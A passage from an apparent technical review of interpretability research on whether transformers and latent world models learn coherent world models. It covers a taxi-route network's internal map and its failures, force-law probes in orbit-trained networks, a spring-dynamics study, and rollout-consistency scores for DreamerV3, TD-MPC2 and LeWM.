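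In the detour test, the researchers sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with its lowest-ranked legal turn, while keeping the destination reachable. Replacing 1% of turns reduced the shortest-path network's share of valid routes from 99% to 66%, and replacing 10% reduced it to 6%. The random-walk network's routes were all still valid with 10% of turns replaced, and 51% were valid with 75% replaced.

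MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024) reported that the network gave directions "without having formed an accurate internal map of the city". This is a claim about the network's internals, but the only internal evidence came from the probe, which succeeded. All the other evidence came from the network's outputs.

### Intersections as directions in the activations

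Beckmann and colleagues studied the 48-layer random-walk network. For each intersection, they averaged the activations from training rides passing through it and subtracted the average over all intersections. This gave each intersection a direction in the 1,600-dimensional activation space. To decode the taxi's position on a new ride, they found the intersection whose average was closest to the current activations. At layer 18, this method was at least 90% accurate for 99.6% of the intersections.

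The directions also reflect geography. A linear function of them predicted the latitude and longitude of intersections left out of the fit, with an R² of 0.988, compared with about 0.5 for an untrained network. The researchers did not test whether the network uses these coordinates.

To test whether the network uses the position itself, they chose two intersections, X and T, that are both one move from the destination but require different moves to reach it. They gave the network a ride that had just arrived at X and edited the activations h at layer 11:

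h′ = h + 1.5u(T) − 1.5u(X),

where u(T) and u(X) are the directions for the two intersections. The edit succeeds if the network's top prediction is now the move that leads from T to the destination. This happened in 93.0% of 200 cases, compared with 0% without an edit and 8.0% when the researchers used the directions of random intersections. In a larger set of nearly 25,000 cases, the edit raised the average probability of the correct move from 10.0% to 56.9%.

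A trained linear probe decoded positions with 98.1% accuracy, but edits along its directions succeeded in at most 59.0% of cases. As with the belief states in Mess3, directions that are good for decoding aren't necessarily good for editing.

### Where each street leads

Like the Othello edits, this edit tests only the next prediction, so the researchers looked for the transition rule in several other ways. First, they passed each intersection's average activations directly through the network's output layer, which revealed the exact set of legal moves for 99.4% of intersections. This shows that the network represents which streets leave an intersection, but not whether it represents where they lead.

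The next test resembles the experiment described for the walker. The researchers used a short input with an origin, a destination, a slot for the current position and a move. They replaced the activations at the first three places with averages from many rides, so that no particular route could determine the result. They then added one intersection's direction at the position slot, in layers 1 to 18, and checked which of the 4,516 intersection directions increased most at the move. The correct next intersection's direction increased most for 76.6% of 8,934 streets and was among the top five for 93.3%.

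This is direct evidence for the transition rule, since guessing would succeed only about once in 4,500 attempts. But the researchers measured the result in the activations, so the test doesn't show whether the network would then predict legal turns from the new intersection.

They also trained one linear probe for each of the eight moves. From the activations during an ordinary ride, each probe predicted the direction of the intersection that its move would reach, whether or not the taxi made that move. On intersections excluded from training, the nearest match to the prediction was correct 89.2% of the time, compared with 0.03% for shuffled targets.

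The second score is higher, but it is weaker evidence about what the network does. Since the intersection directions reflect geography, a probe could learn a general rule such as "shift the position one block north" and apply it to unfamiliar intersections, even if the network never performs that calculation. Beckmann and colleagues nevertheless prefer the probe for comparing networks. In a smaller random-walk network, the top-five score on the editing test fell from 59.3% to 32.2% late in training, while the probe's accuracy rose from 72.4% to 82.6%. They suggest that the averaged input becomes too artificial as the network learns to rely on several earlier positions. That is plausible, but it means the strongest evidence for the transition rule comes from one network.

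### Reading earlier positions

Beckmann and colleagues tested whether the network updates its position with each move or recalculates it from all the turns so far. When they removed the position information available from earlier moves at the latest move, the accuracy of decoding the current intersection fell from 99.8% to 14.8% on rides of 27 to 34 moves. When they instead removed information about the earlier turns, accuracy was 99.0%. The network therefore relies on the positions it has already computed.

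The network uses more than the most recent earlier position. Accuracy was 60.0% when the researchers preserved only that position, 91.7% when they preserved the last six, and 99.2% when they preserved the last twenty. They call this range of earlier positions the look-back window.

The edits don't show how the network computed those earlier positions. The rides were longer than 18 moves, so some of the first 18 layers must process several moves at once, as in the associative algorithm.

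### Heading for the destination

Besides legal turns, the network represents the compass bearing from the taxi's current intersection to its destination. Beckmann and colleagues call this representation a goal compass. They sorted rides into 16 groups by the bearing, θ, and averaged the activations in each group to get a vector μ(θ). Summing cos(θ)μ(θ) over the groups gives one axis, and summing sin(θ)μ(θ) gives a second. The angle of the activations in the plane of these axes estimates the bearing. On new rides, the median error was 18.1°, compared with 90° for guessing.

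When the researchers set the compass to a chosen bearing and let the network make 12 moves, it travelled in roughly that direction. When they removed the compass, the share of rides that reached destinations 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94% to 23%, but over 99% of moves remained legal. Removing a random plane had no such effect. So the network uses one representation to determine which turns are legal and another to choose between them.

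The network learned from random walks, so its long, wandering routes do not show that it lacks a map. Subtracting a single direction from its activations shortened the routes from an average of 3.72 times the shortest path to 1.26 times, while the share of rides that ended at the destination fell only from 94.7% to 88.6%.

### How an accurate map can produce illegal turns

The 4,516 directions for different intersections overlap. 244 dimensions account for 90% of their variation, and the average angle between a direction and its nearest neighbour is 48.1°. Because of this overlap, called superposition, activating one intersection's direction partly activates others.

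Suppose the activations point along the true intersection's direction with strength w, and the cosine of the angle between this direction and a wrong one is c. The wrong intersection then receives a signal of strength cw without any error having occurred. Other activity in the network adds noise, and the wrong intersection becomes the strongest if the noise favours it by more than

(1 − c)w.

In a typical mild slip, w is 360 and c is 0.65, so the noise has to make up a difference of 126. For an almost unrelated intersection, with c = 0.08, the difference would be 331, but it falls to 157 if the true signal weakens to 171. When the signal is weak, the network can therefore confuse the true intersection with one that has little in common with it.

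The effect of an overlap depends on which intersections are involved. The map has 104 different sets of legal moves, and 91% of the intersection directions are closer to the average for their own set than to the average for any other set. The lattice and Othello networks showed the same legal-move grouping when they learned new tasks. Here the grouping limits the damage because, in a typical mild slip, the wrong intersection has the same legal moves as the true one. The next turn is therefore still legal, and the look-back window can often correct the position before the difference matters. In a sample of test rides, the network's strongest intersection was wrong at 1.52% of steps, and it returned to the correct one within five moves about two thirds of the time.

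Grouping helps the network predict the next turn, which may be why it first arose, whether or not it also makes mistakes less harmful. After 3,000 training steps, the smaller network's intersection directions gave the exact set of legal moves for 98.0% of intersections, but only 21.8% of intersections could be decoded with at least 90% accuracy. The network learned which moves were legal before it learned to tell intersections in the same group apart.

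To study the harmful mistakes, Beckmann and colleagues repeated the conditions used to reconstruct the map. The test pairs were a median of 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in the training data. The network reached its destination on 81% of rides, and its position could be decoded with 99% accuracy, but 8.5% of rides included an illegal turn. Over half of these failures happened at least 60 moves into a ride, with the destination at least 20 moves away. Such states make up 0.1% of the training distribution, and the true signal is unusually weak in them.

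The researchers sorted 1,681 illegal turns by the activations just before each one. They then removed the noise from the dimensions that encode position and kept the signal for the true intersection.

| Activations before the illegal turn | Share of illegal turns | Reduction in illegal-turn probability after clearing noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A wrong intersection that overlaps with the true one is strongest | 25% | 80% |
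| The true intersection is strongest, but wrong ones also influence the output | 24% | 90% |
| A wrong intersection with little overlap is strongest | 29% | 63% |
| A signal to give up and stop the ride is active | 16% | 74% |

Most of the remaining turns had a very low probability and came up by chance, because the test samples turns instead of always taking the most likely one.

The researchers could also cause such failures. They took 400 undisturbed states late in a ride and added the direction of a wrong intersection that was already partly active. At the highest strength, 48% of the network's top predictions became illegal, and all of those turns would have been legal at the added intersection. Adding random directions caused illegal predictions in 12% of cases.

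*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) cautions that superposition is an initial theory that may yet be disproved. The explanation of the taxi failures doesn't depend on the whole theory, since the overlap between directions has been measured. Some of the noise has a structure that the researchers haven't identified. When they averaged the noise over 24 visits to the same intersection, it shrank to 30% of its size, while purely random noise would have shrunk to 21%.

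### What the compression test measures

Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes from the compression test. In every pair, including the 94 that failed the test, the activations at the end of both routes encoded the correct shared intersection. So the network represented the two routes as leading to the same place, and the disagreement arose during the continuations.

To check this, they kept pairs of 12-move routes fixed and changed only the destination. The compression score was 0.983 for destinations up to four moves away and 0.167 for those more than 60 moves away. Illegal turns were about 150 times as frequent for the more distant group. The score therefore depends on how reliably the network follows a long ride, as well as on whether it merges equivalent histories. A poor network can also score too well if it makes similar mistakes after both routes. Early in training,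 the smaller network scored 0.404 for this reason, although it stayed on the map for only 1.8% of rides.

However, the transition rule applies to long rides too. If a network represents two routes identically at one moment but then treats the same continuation differently after each, it has not kept the two histories merged. The compression score still detects a failure, but it doesn't show that the failure occurs at the end of the two routes, as a reader would naturally assume.

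### Supplying the correct position

If the network represents the street map accurately but tracks the current position poorly, supplying the correct position should help. To test this, Beckmann and colleagues followed each ride on the true map and, after every move, added the direction representing the correct intersection to the network's activations at layer 11.

| Test | Without reinforcement | With reinforcement |
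| --- | --- | --- |
| Rides that stay on the map | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Detour rides that reach the destination | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 |

Reinforcement removed about two thirds of the failures in the first test but only about a quarter in the detour test. About 11% of detour rides end because the network stops at the wrong intersection, which is a separate problem. The fixed strength of the added signal might also be too low for the most disturbed states. Even when the network receives its correct position at every step, 28% of detour rides still fail, so a weak position signal is only part of the explanation. The improvement shows that the network can use a correct position when researchers supply it, but in normal use the network has to find that position by itself.

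### Networks that learned from shortest paths

The reinterpretation applies to the random-walk network. The same methods gave very different results for the other two networks from 2024:

| Measure | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intersections decoded with at least 90% accuracy | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where the position edit usually works | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
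| Next intersection found by the street probes | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Exact set of legal moves recovered | 18.1% | 22.3% | 99.4% |
| Detour rides that reach the destination | 0.0% | 0.2% | 63.1% |

The decoding scores probably understate what the shortest-path network represents. In a separate experiment, a trained linear probe decoded its position with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 53.9% for the method based on averages. So the network contains the information, but not as one consistent direction per intersection. Edits along the probe's directions worked in only 20.5% of cases, fewer than edits based on averages. The 2024 conclusion still holds for these networks. They do have a goal compass, which helps explain how they find good routes without much of a map.

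The type of route seems to matter more than the amount of training. The noisy-path network did far worse than the random-walk network, even though it has the same architecture and processed more training data in total (8.4 billion symbols against 4.7 billion). Random walks, like random Othello games, cover many more states than purposeful ones.

Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, found a similar contrast in small grids whose squares had new names in every sequence. They erased the activations at all earlier direction words from a chosen layer onward and tested whether the network could still complete a loop. For loops of four or more moves, a network trained on random walks failed when the erasure started in an early layer but was always correct when it started at layer 8 or later, because by then the network had combined the directions into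 a position. Networks trained to produce shortest paths depended on the direction words throughout. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the networks differed in task as well as routes. In the last layers of the random-walk network, all the central squares, which permit the same moves, merged into one cluster.

Longer training and a different objective also help. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* used the same random walks but trained for six passes through the data instead of one, because performance had not levelled off after the first. When random legal turns replaced 75% of the network's choices, 85% of its routes were valid, compared with 74% for the 2024 network. The researchers then trained another network that also had to predict its own next activation vector from the current vector and the next turn. This added task, which amounts to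 training for transition consistency, raised the figure to 95%. The map reconstructed from this network's outputs still had false streets, but they were sparse and mostly local.

### Does an unreliable map count as a world model?

By Vafa and colleagues' definition, the network does not recover the street map. A network recovers the map only if, after every legal route, it allows all the legal continuations and no others. The definition suits their purpose of finding out whether people could rely on such a network after a detour or use one to learn about an unfamiliar domain. An internal map is little help to a driver who has to reroute if the network can't locate the taxi on it. The state representation itself is also unreliable, because the position signal depends partly on how many moves the taxi has made and how unusual its route was, a dependence that transition consistency rules out.

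Beckmann and colleagues respond that a definition based on outputs can't distinguish a network with a false map from one that has a good map but sometimes loses its place. This matters because the first network would need to learn the streets, while the second might need only more practice with long rides and distant destinations. The researchers therefore propose asking which abilities a network has and when these work together, instead of whether it has a world model.

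The evidence favours the preprint's account of the random-walk network on rides like those in its training data. The network represents its position and uses it to choose turns. When that represented position was edited, the network usually produced the right next position in at least one direct test. This updating becomes unreliable on long rides far from the destination, so the behavioural conclusion about detours remains correct even if the reconstructed map poorly reflects what the network represents. The preprint appeared only in September 2026, so Vafa and colleagues have had little time to reply and others have had little time to repeat the experiments.

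Training the network on more long rides would provide further evidence on the disagreement. If the illegal turns disappeared while the intersection directions stayed mostly the same, that would support the view that the map was already adequate. If the directions changed substantially, it would be harder to separate the quality of the map from the network's ability to track its position on it.

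## Force laws and ellipses in networks trained on planetary orbits

At least two rules predict the same planetary orbit. Kepler found in the early 17th century that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus, and Newton later derived this shape from his law of gravitational force. A network that learns only from planets' positions could use either rule, or neither, and its predictions on ordinary orbits might not show which.

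### Two rules for one orbit

The first rule is geometric. We fit an ellipse to the planet's past positions and move the planet further along it so that the line from the sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times (Kepler's second law).

The second rule uses force. Gravity pulls the planet towards the sun with a force F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Dividing by the planet's mass gives its acceleration a. If v is the planet's velocity and d is a short time, then

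r(t + d) ≈ r(t) + vd + ½ad²

r(t − d) ≈ r(t) − vd + ½ad²

where r(t) is now the planet's position at time t. Adding the two lines removes the velocity, and rearranging gives

r(t + d) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − d) + ad².

So the last two positions and the current acceleration are enough to take a step.

For example, a planet follows a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where G times the sun's mass is 1. It is now at (1, 0), and 0.2 time units ago it was at (0.9801, −0.1987). Its acceleration is (−1, 0), so ad² is (−0.04, 0) and the formula gives (0.9799, 0.1987) as the next position. The geometric rule moves the planet 0.2 radians along its ellipse, which here is a circle, to (0.9801, 0.1987). The two predictions differ by about 0.0001.

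The state is the planet's position and velocity, plus the sun's mass if that varies. The force law and the ellipse both update this state correctly for an undisturbed planet. If something pushed the planet off course, their predictions would differ, because an ellipse fitted to positions from before the push would no longer match the planet's path.

### Accurate orbits and nonsensical forces

In the 2025 study that found legal-move grouping, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens. Each system had up to ten planets, and the network received their positions either every week or every six months. They sorted each coordinate into one of 7,000 bins between −50 and 50 AU, where 1 AU is the distance from the Earth to the sun.

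The network predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999. That score is high partly because planets move little in a week. Judging by the reported errors, repeating the latest position would give an R² of about 0.998 one step ahead, measured against each orbit's average position. But after a 100-step rollout, the network's mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from repeating the last known position.

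The researchers then fine-tuned the network to output the force on a planet. For our own solar system, they supplied 1% of the true forces, and the network's predictions for the rest were poor. They also fine-tuned it to predict the size of the force in about 10,000 other systems, and used symbolic regression, an automatic search for a short formula, to describe its predictions in terms of the two masses and the distance. They repeated the search on five samples. One sample gave

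F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

and another gave F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)). All five formulas were different and none resembled Newton's law. Three of them didn't include the distance at all. When the researchers applied the same search to predictions from a simple method that had access to the true state, it recovered the correct law every time.

Vafa and colleagues seem to overstate their result when they conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The five samples were random draws from the predictions of one fine-tuned network on one test set, so the same function produced all of them. More likely, no short formula fits that function well, and the search returned a different poor fit each time.

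The test is also harder than it looks because the force is proportional to the planet's mass, which can't be inferred from the orbit when planets are much lighter than the sun. A heavy planet and a light one then follow the same path. To help with this, the researchers included two force values from every test orbit in the fine-tuning data, but the network would have had to retain them for 1,000 orbits. The comparison method received the masses directly.

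But this can't explain the whole failure. In the test on our solar system, the researchers removed the effect of the masses by scaling the forces so that the largest on each orbit was 1, and the predictions were still poor. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies move visibly and their motion reveals the masses. The formula for that network, F ∝ m₁/eʳ, was also wrong.

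### The inductive bias probe

A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some generalisations over others when the data allow several. Vafa and colleagues argue that a network with a world model should generalise from new examples according to the state. Their inductive bias probe tests this through fine-tuning, so unlike the probes described so far, it doesn't read anything from the activations. For processes with finitely many states, it works as follows:

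1. Assign 0 or 1 to each state at random.
2. Label 100 input sequences with the values of the states they lead to.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on these examples and record its answers for other sequences.
4. Repeat the whole procedure with 100 different random assignments.
5. Compare the answers for pairs of sequences across all the fine-tuned copies.

For the walker, R and R R L both lead to position 2. The labels depend only on position, so a network that generalises by position should give the two sequences the same answer in every copy. R and R R lead to different positions, so their answers should agree only by chance. This gives two scores:

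R-IB = P(same answer | same state)

D-IB = 1 − P(same answer | different states)

R and D stand for respecting and distinguishing states. The researchers rescaled both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both scores are needed because a network that output 1 for every input would respect states perfectly without distinguishing any.

They applied the probe to five architectures trained either on Othello or on a walker that moves along a line of up to five positions. This walker is the original one with an extra move for staying in place. On the five-position line, every network's top prediction was always legal, and in Othello it was legal at least 99% of the time. The table shows some of the results, where "untrained" means that fine-tuning started from random weights. Mamba-2, like an LSTM, carries information forward from step to step.

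| Network | R-IB, line | D-IB, line | R-IB, Othello | D-IB, Othello |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained on moves | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, trained on moves | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2, trained on moves | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

On the line, the transformer did worst of the five trained architectures, and scores generally fell as the number of positions increased. In Othello, learning to predict moves did not improve the transformer's first score and lowered its second.

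To test whether the networks group states by their legal moves, the researchers split the pairs of sequences with different states into those that allow the same next moves and those that don't. The trained Othello transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for the first group and 0.63 for the second. On the line, the corresponding scores were 0.63 and 0.71. All five architectures scored lower for the first group in both settings. A network fine-tuned to output Othello boards also often produced a wrong board that allowed exactly the right moves.

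These results show what a network learns easily from a few examples, so they don't contradict the accurate board probes described earlier. Random labels are hard to learn for a network that represents the board square by square, because two boards that differ in one disc would have very similar activations but unrelated labels. A network could therefore represent every board accurately and still have a low D-IB. A low R-IB is harder to explain this way, because it means the fine-tuned network's answers depend on something other than the board, such as the order of the moves.

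Training on moves helped a great deal with simpler functions of the board. For example, it raised the transformer's accuracy at judging which colour had more discs from 75% to 96%. Across three such tasks, networks that scored better on the probe tended to perform better. The correlations ranged from 0.46 to 0.97, but each was based on only a handful of networks.

The orbit version of the probe uses labels that are linear functions of the true state, six numbers giving the relative position, relative velocity and masses. The researchers fine-tuned 100 copies of the orbit network and checked whether orbits with similar states produced similar outputs. The network's outputs were often similar for very different states and different for similar ones.

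### A poor map of space

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause of this failure, starting with the bins. The network represents each of the 7,000 bins by an embedding, a vector of 768 numbers that is random before training. Neighbouring bins therefore start with unrelated embeddings, and the network has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

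In the released network, a linear probe on the embeddings recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. The probe's predictions for points on a circular orbit formed four blurred clouds, one for each quarter of the circle. The researchers argue that a network without an accurate map of space can't compute distances, and so can't compute gravity.

They then trained small transformers on sine waves to find out what affects the map. With V bins and D training tokens, its error followed

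1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15.

Doubling the number of bins required about 2.2 times as much data to produce an equally good map. Increasing the embedding size beyond about eight dimensions hardly helped.

The poor map may not be why the network failed to learn the force. The network's later layers can combine embeddings nonlinearly, and they evidently locate planets well enough to predict their next positions very accurately.

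Rounding the positions may matter more. For the Earth, the term ad² in the step formula is about 0.015 AU over a week, roughly the width of one bin. For a planet as far out as Neptune, it is about a thousandth of a bin. So in most of the weekly data, rounding hides the force's effect in any three consecutive positions, and the network has to use a longer history. In the six-monthly data, the Earth travels halfway around the sun between observations, which is far too long a step for the formula.

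Liu and colleagues removed the bins and gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Their simulated planets orbited a fixed sun, with the same units and time step (0.2) as the example above. At first, small errors accumulated during rollouts until the planet fell into the sun or flew away. Rounding to bins had helped to contain such errors. To fix the problem, they added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to predict from slightly wrong inputs. With the best amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave more accurate rollouts than bins at every size of training set.

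### Two positions or a hundred

Even with these changes, the networks didn't represent force precisely. Liu and colleagues therefore limited how many past positions a network could use, since the step formula needs only two. They fitted linear probes for the force and the ellipse's parameters, and reported the best score from any part of the network.

| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for ellipse parameters |
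| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The researchers probed for the force's size and its two components. For the ellipse, they probed for the lengths of its two axes and the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector, which points towards the planet's closest approach to the sun and is longer for more elongated orbits. As they increased the number of positions from 2 to 100, the force scores fell and the ellipse scores rose.

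The networks with longer histories also predicted more accurately. We would expect this if they fit a curve, because many points determine an ellipse even if each is slightly inaccurate. If we chose a network by prediction error alone, we would therefore choose the one that represents force less precisely.

Liu and colleagues conclude that a short context makes a transformer learn Newtonian forces instead of fitting curves. But limiting the context to two positions makes the network's rule local whatever the network computes from them, so only the probes provide evidence that it uses force.

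### Could the force probe succeed trivially?

The step formula can be turned around to give the acceleration:

a ≈ [r(t + d) − 2r(t) + r(t − d)] / d².

The right-hand side is a linear combination of the next position, which the network has to output, and the two positions it received. If the network's last layers still contain both inputs alongside its prediction, a linear probe can combine the three to recover the force. This would work however the network made its prediction, even by fitting ellipses, as long as the prediction was accurate enough. The triviality conditions described for the walker would miss this case, because they apply to the input and the output separately.

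This objection is inferred from the formula; Liu and colleagues don't discuss it, and it doesn't fully explain their result. The formula is accurate only if the force changes little during a step, and on some orbits in their data it changes a lot. On the tightest and most elongated orbits, the planet passes 0.1 from the sun, where its acceleration is 100. Applied to that position and the ones a step before and after, the formula would give only about 19. If the probes were tested on such orbits, combining three positions could not have produced an R² of 0.999.

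The same orbit also creates a problem for the Newtonian interpretation. The planet's x-coordinate is 0.1 at its closest approach and −0.29 one step later, but a network that computed the correct force and applied the step formula once would predict −3.5. An accurate network must do something else on orbits like this, perhaps in addition to computing the force.

A probe could also recover the force from the planet's current position alone. The sun has the same mass in all of Liu and colleagues' data, so a planet's acceleration depends only on its current position, which is one of the inputs. They also probed the hidden layers of the feedforward blocks, where many neurons compute different nonlinear functions of the input. A weighted sum of enough such functions can approximate a smooth function of two coordinates, even if the weights inside the network are random. This could help explain why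 the probe for the size of the force succeeded, since the size is not a linear combination of positions.

Several controls would show how much these explanations matter:

- Fit the force probe directly to the two input positions and the true next position, and report the scores separately for gentle and tight orbits.
- Fit it to an untrained network with the same architecture.
- Compare the layers where the force and the predicted next position first become decodable. A network that uses the force to make its prediction should represent the force first.
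- Edit the force before the prediction appears. Adding 1 to the acceleration should move the predicted position by about 0.04 if the network applies the step formula.

Liu and colleagues do not report either baseline or any edits. They give probe scores for each layer, but not for the predicted next position. So their results show that the force is easy to decode from the two-position network, but not that the network uses it.

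The ellipse probes need similar baselines. A planet moves more slowly when far from the sun, so its average position over an orbit lies on the opposite side of the sun from its closest approach. A probe could therefore recover the direction of the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector from an attention head that only averages past positions, even if the network doesn't fit an ellipse.

Accurate prediction doesn't always make the force easy to decode. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained transformers about the same size as the 2025 network, but on rounded coordinates and far fewer orbits. Adding a component that computes the bodies' relative positions and motions reduced the error of 128-step rollouts from 0.203 to 0.063 AU². But linear probes for acceleration failed almost completely on both versions, with errors of 0.987 and 0.988, where a probe that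 always answers zero would score 1. These networks output a probability for each coordinate bin, so their activations need not contain the next position as a number that a linear probe could use.

Christou and colleagues also show why force scores need baselines. They trained networks to predict force alongside position and measured how well the predicted force directions matched the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. On a selected orbit, the networks scored 0.373. Replacing a network's predictions with their average, a single fixed vector, raised the score to 0.388.

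### Three rival rules for a spring

The controls missing from the orbit studies are practical, and researchers had already used several of them on a simpler system. In *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024) trained 25 small transformers to predict the position x and velocity v of a mass on a spring. The spring's stiffness and the time step varied between sequences, so each network had to infer from earlier points how to compute the next one.

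They considered three methods that a network could use. One is exact. If the spring oscillates without friction at frequency 1 and the time step is 0.2, then

x′ = 0.980x + 0.199v

v′ = −0.199x + 0.980v.

The four coefficients form a matrix, the matrix exponential, which takes any state to the next one. The second method, a Taylor expansion, approximates these coefficients by adding successive corrections. Its first approximation here is x′ = x + 0.2v and v′ = v − 0.2x. The third, a linear multistep method, combines positions, velocities and their rates of change from several earlier steps.

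Linear probes could decode the coefficients for all three methods, with a best R² of 0.84 for the matrix exponential, 0.67 for the Taylor expansion and 0.66 for the multistep method. All the coefficients depend on the same frequency and time step, so a network that computes one set will often contain enough information for a probe to approximate the others.

The researchers tested which method the networks used by fitting the probes in reverse, predicting activations from each method's coefficients. The matrix exponential explained up to 78% of the variation in the activations, compared with 53% and 42% for the alternatives. They then replaced the activations with these reconstructions and ran the rest of the network. With the matrix exponential, 18 of the 25 networks still predicted better than guessing, compared with 11 for each of the other methods. Changing the time step used to build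 the reconstruction also changed the predictions as intended, most successfully with the matrix exponential.

Kantamneni and colleagues also generated artificial activations from the matrix exponential alone. Although these activations contained nothing from the other two methods, probes recovered those methods' coefficients from them about as well as from the real networks. The coefficients decoded from the real networks for those two methods are therefore probably by-products of the matrix exponential. A similar test for orbits would generate activations from ellipse parameters alone and check how well a probe could decode the force.

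The data also helped to distinguish the methods, because some sequences had time steps almost as long as a full oscillation, where the two approximate methods break down but the exact one doesn't. The tight orbits in Liu and colleagues' data could serve the same purpose for the step formula.

The results were much weaker for springs with friction, where the matrix exponential explained at most 16% of the variation in the activations. The researchers don't rule out that the networks combine the matrix exponential with other methods. Orbits are likely to be harder still because, unlike a spring's force, gravity is not proportional to distance. No single matrix therefore takes every position and velocity to the next, and researchers would have to specify more complicated candidate rules before comparing them.

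## Learned simulators and video models trained on pixels

Researchers who studied the orbit networks had to guess which rule a network might use, because a transformer has no separate part that updates the state. A latent world model, by contrast, has an encoder that turns recent images into a vector and a separate learned transition function that predicts the next vector from the current one and an action. Researchers can therefore run the transition function by itself, choose its inputs, and compare its predictions with what actually happens.

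For example, a camera might film a pendulum with a motor at its pivot. The encoder turns the last few frames into a vector z. If the motor pushes clockwise, the transition function f̂ predicts the next vector as f̂(z, clockwise). Applying f̂ again to that vector and the next push predicts two steps ahead without any new images. A controller can use such rollouts to compare many sequences of pushes and carry out the one with the best predicted outcome.

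### Training without the true state

The system never receives the pendulum's angle or speed. It is trained to predict the vector that its own encoder produces for the next image. The encoder could make this prediction trivial by giving every image the same vector. Researchers call this collapse, and it is the same problem as encoding all of the walker's positions as 0. Training therefore has to include something that prevents collapse.

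Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider compared three systems that handle this differently:

- DreamerV3 also learns to reconstruct the images and to predict the reward, a score for success at the task.
- TD-MPC2 doesn't reconstruct images, but learns to predict the reward and how much more reward will follow.
- LeWM uses neither. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, trained it with two terms, one for the error in the predicted next vector and one that pushes the vectors towards a Gaussian distribution, so that they can't all be the same.

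DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 learn a controller along with the world model. LeWM learns only to predict, and a separate planner uses its predictions to choose actions.

The researchers tested the systems on three simulated tasks. In Pendulum, a motor has to swing a pole upright and balance it. In CartPole, the pole stands on a cart, and the only way to move it is to push the cart left or right. In Reacher, an arm with two joints has to touch a target. The tasks are deliberately simple, with a state described by at most six numbers that the simulator provides exactly. The researchers trained four copies of each system on images and another four on the true state, which includes the velocities.

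### Latent rollout consistency

Transition consistency requires the encoding of the next state to match the network's own update of the current one. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider turned this condition into a score called latent rollout consistency (LRC). They start a rollout at the beginning of a recorded episode, supply the actions from the recording, and compare the prediction after H steps with the encoder's vector for what really happened:

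LRC(H) = 1 − Σ‖z − ẑ‖² / Σ‖z − z̄‖²

Here z is the encoder's vector at step H, ẑ is the predicted vector, and z̄ is the average of z over all episodes. The sums run over 1,000 episodes of random actions. A perfect model scores 100% at every horizon, a model that always predicts z̄ scores 0%, and a model that predicts worse than that scores below 0%.

Suppose three walks end at positions 2, 3 and 4, which a network encodes as 20, 30 and 40. The rollouts predict 22, 30 and 36, so the squared errors add up to 4 + 0 + 16 = 20. The squared distances of the encoded values from their average, 30, add up to 200, so the consistency is 1 − 20/200 = 90%.

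Computing the score doesn't require the true state, so researchers could use it on systems whose state is unknown. However, a collapsed encoder can also score highly, so the researchers also trained nonlinear probes to decode the state. The score also depends on scale. If an encoder represents position with large numbers and velocity with small ones, errors in velocity will hardly lower the score until they affect the position.

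### Adding noise to a perfect simulator

Before testing the learned systems, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider ran an experiment without any learning. A planner controlled CartPole, using the true simulator to predict the effects of its actions. At each decision, it simulated 50 random action sequences, carried out the first action of the best one, observed the result and planned again. The researchers then added noise to either the transitions or the encoding.

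| Where the noise enters | Decoding of the state | Consistency | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transitions, with the state given directly | Perfect, linear or nonlinear | Falls | Falls with consistency |
| Transitions, with the state in scrambled coordinates | Linear poor even without noise, nonlinear perfect | Falls | Falls with consistency |
| Encoder, with exact transitions | Stays high | Collapses | Can stay high |

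In the first row, the case mentioned earlier, the planner had the exact state at every step but made bad decisions because it mispredicted the consequences. In the second row, linear decoding is poor only because of the coordinates, much as it was for the Othello boards when researchers probed for black and white.

In the third row, the transition function is exactly right, but the new consistency score still collapses because a small error in the starting state grows during the rollout. A low score therefore shows that the rollouts fail, but not whether the encoder or the transition function is responsible. The planner can cope with the growing error because it restarts from a new observation after each decision.

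### High reward with inaccurate rollouts

When trained on images, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 earned high rewards even though their rollouts went wrong within a few steps. The table shows each system's consistency after 10 steps of CartPole. The number in brackets is the error of a velocity probe as a percentage of the error of a probe trained on shuffled labels.

| Input | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | LeWM |
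| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True state | 95.2% (2.3%) | 97.4% (1.2%) | 100.0% (0.7%) |
| Images | 63.8% (9.5%) | 29.6% (11.5%) | 96.7% (10.2%) |
| Images and true velocities | 37.9% (8.1%) | 80.8% (1.9%) | 99.6% (1.3%) |
| Single image | – | 27.7% (130.6%) | 79.4% (130.4%) |
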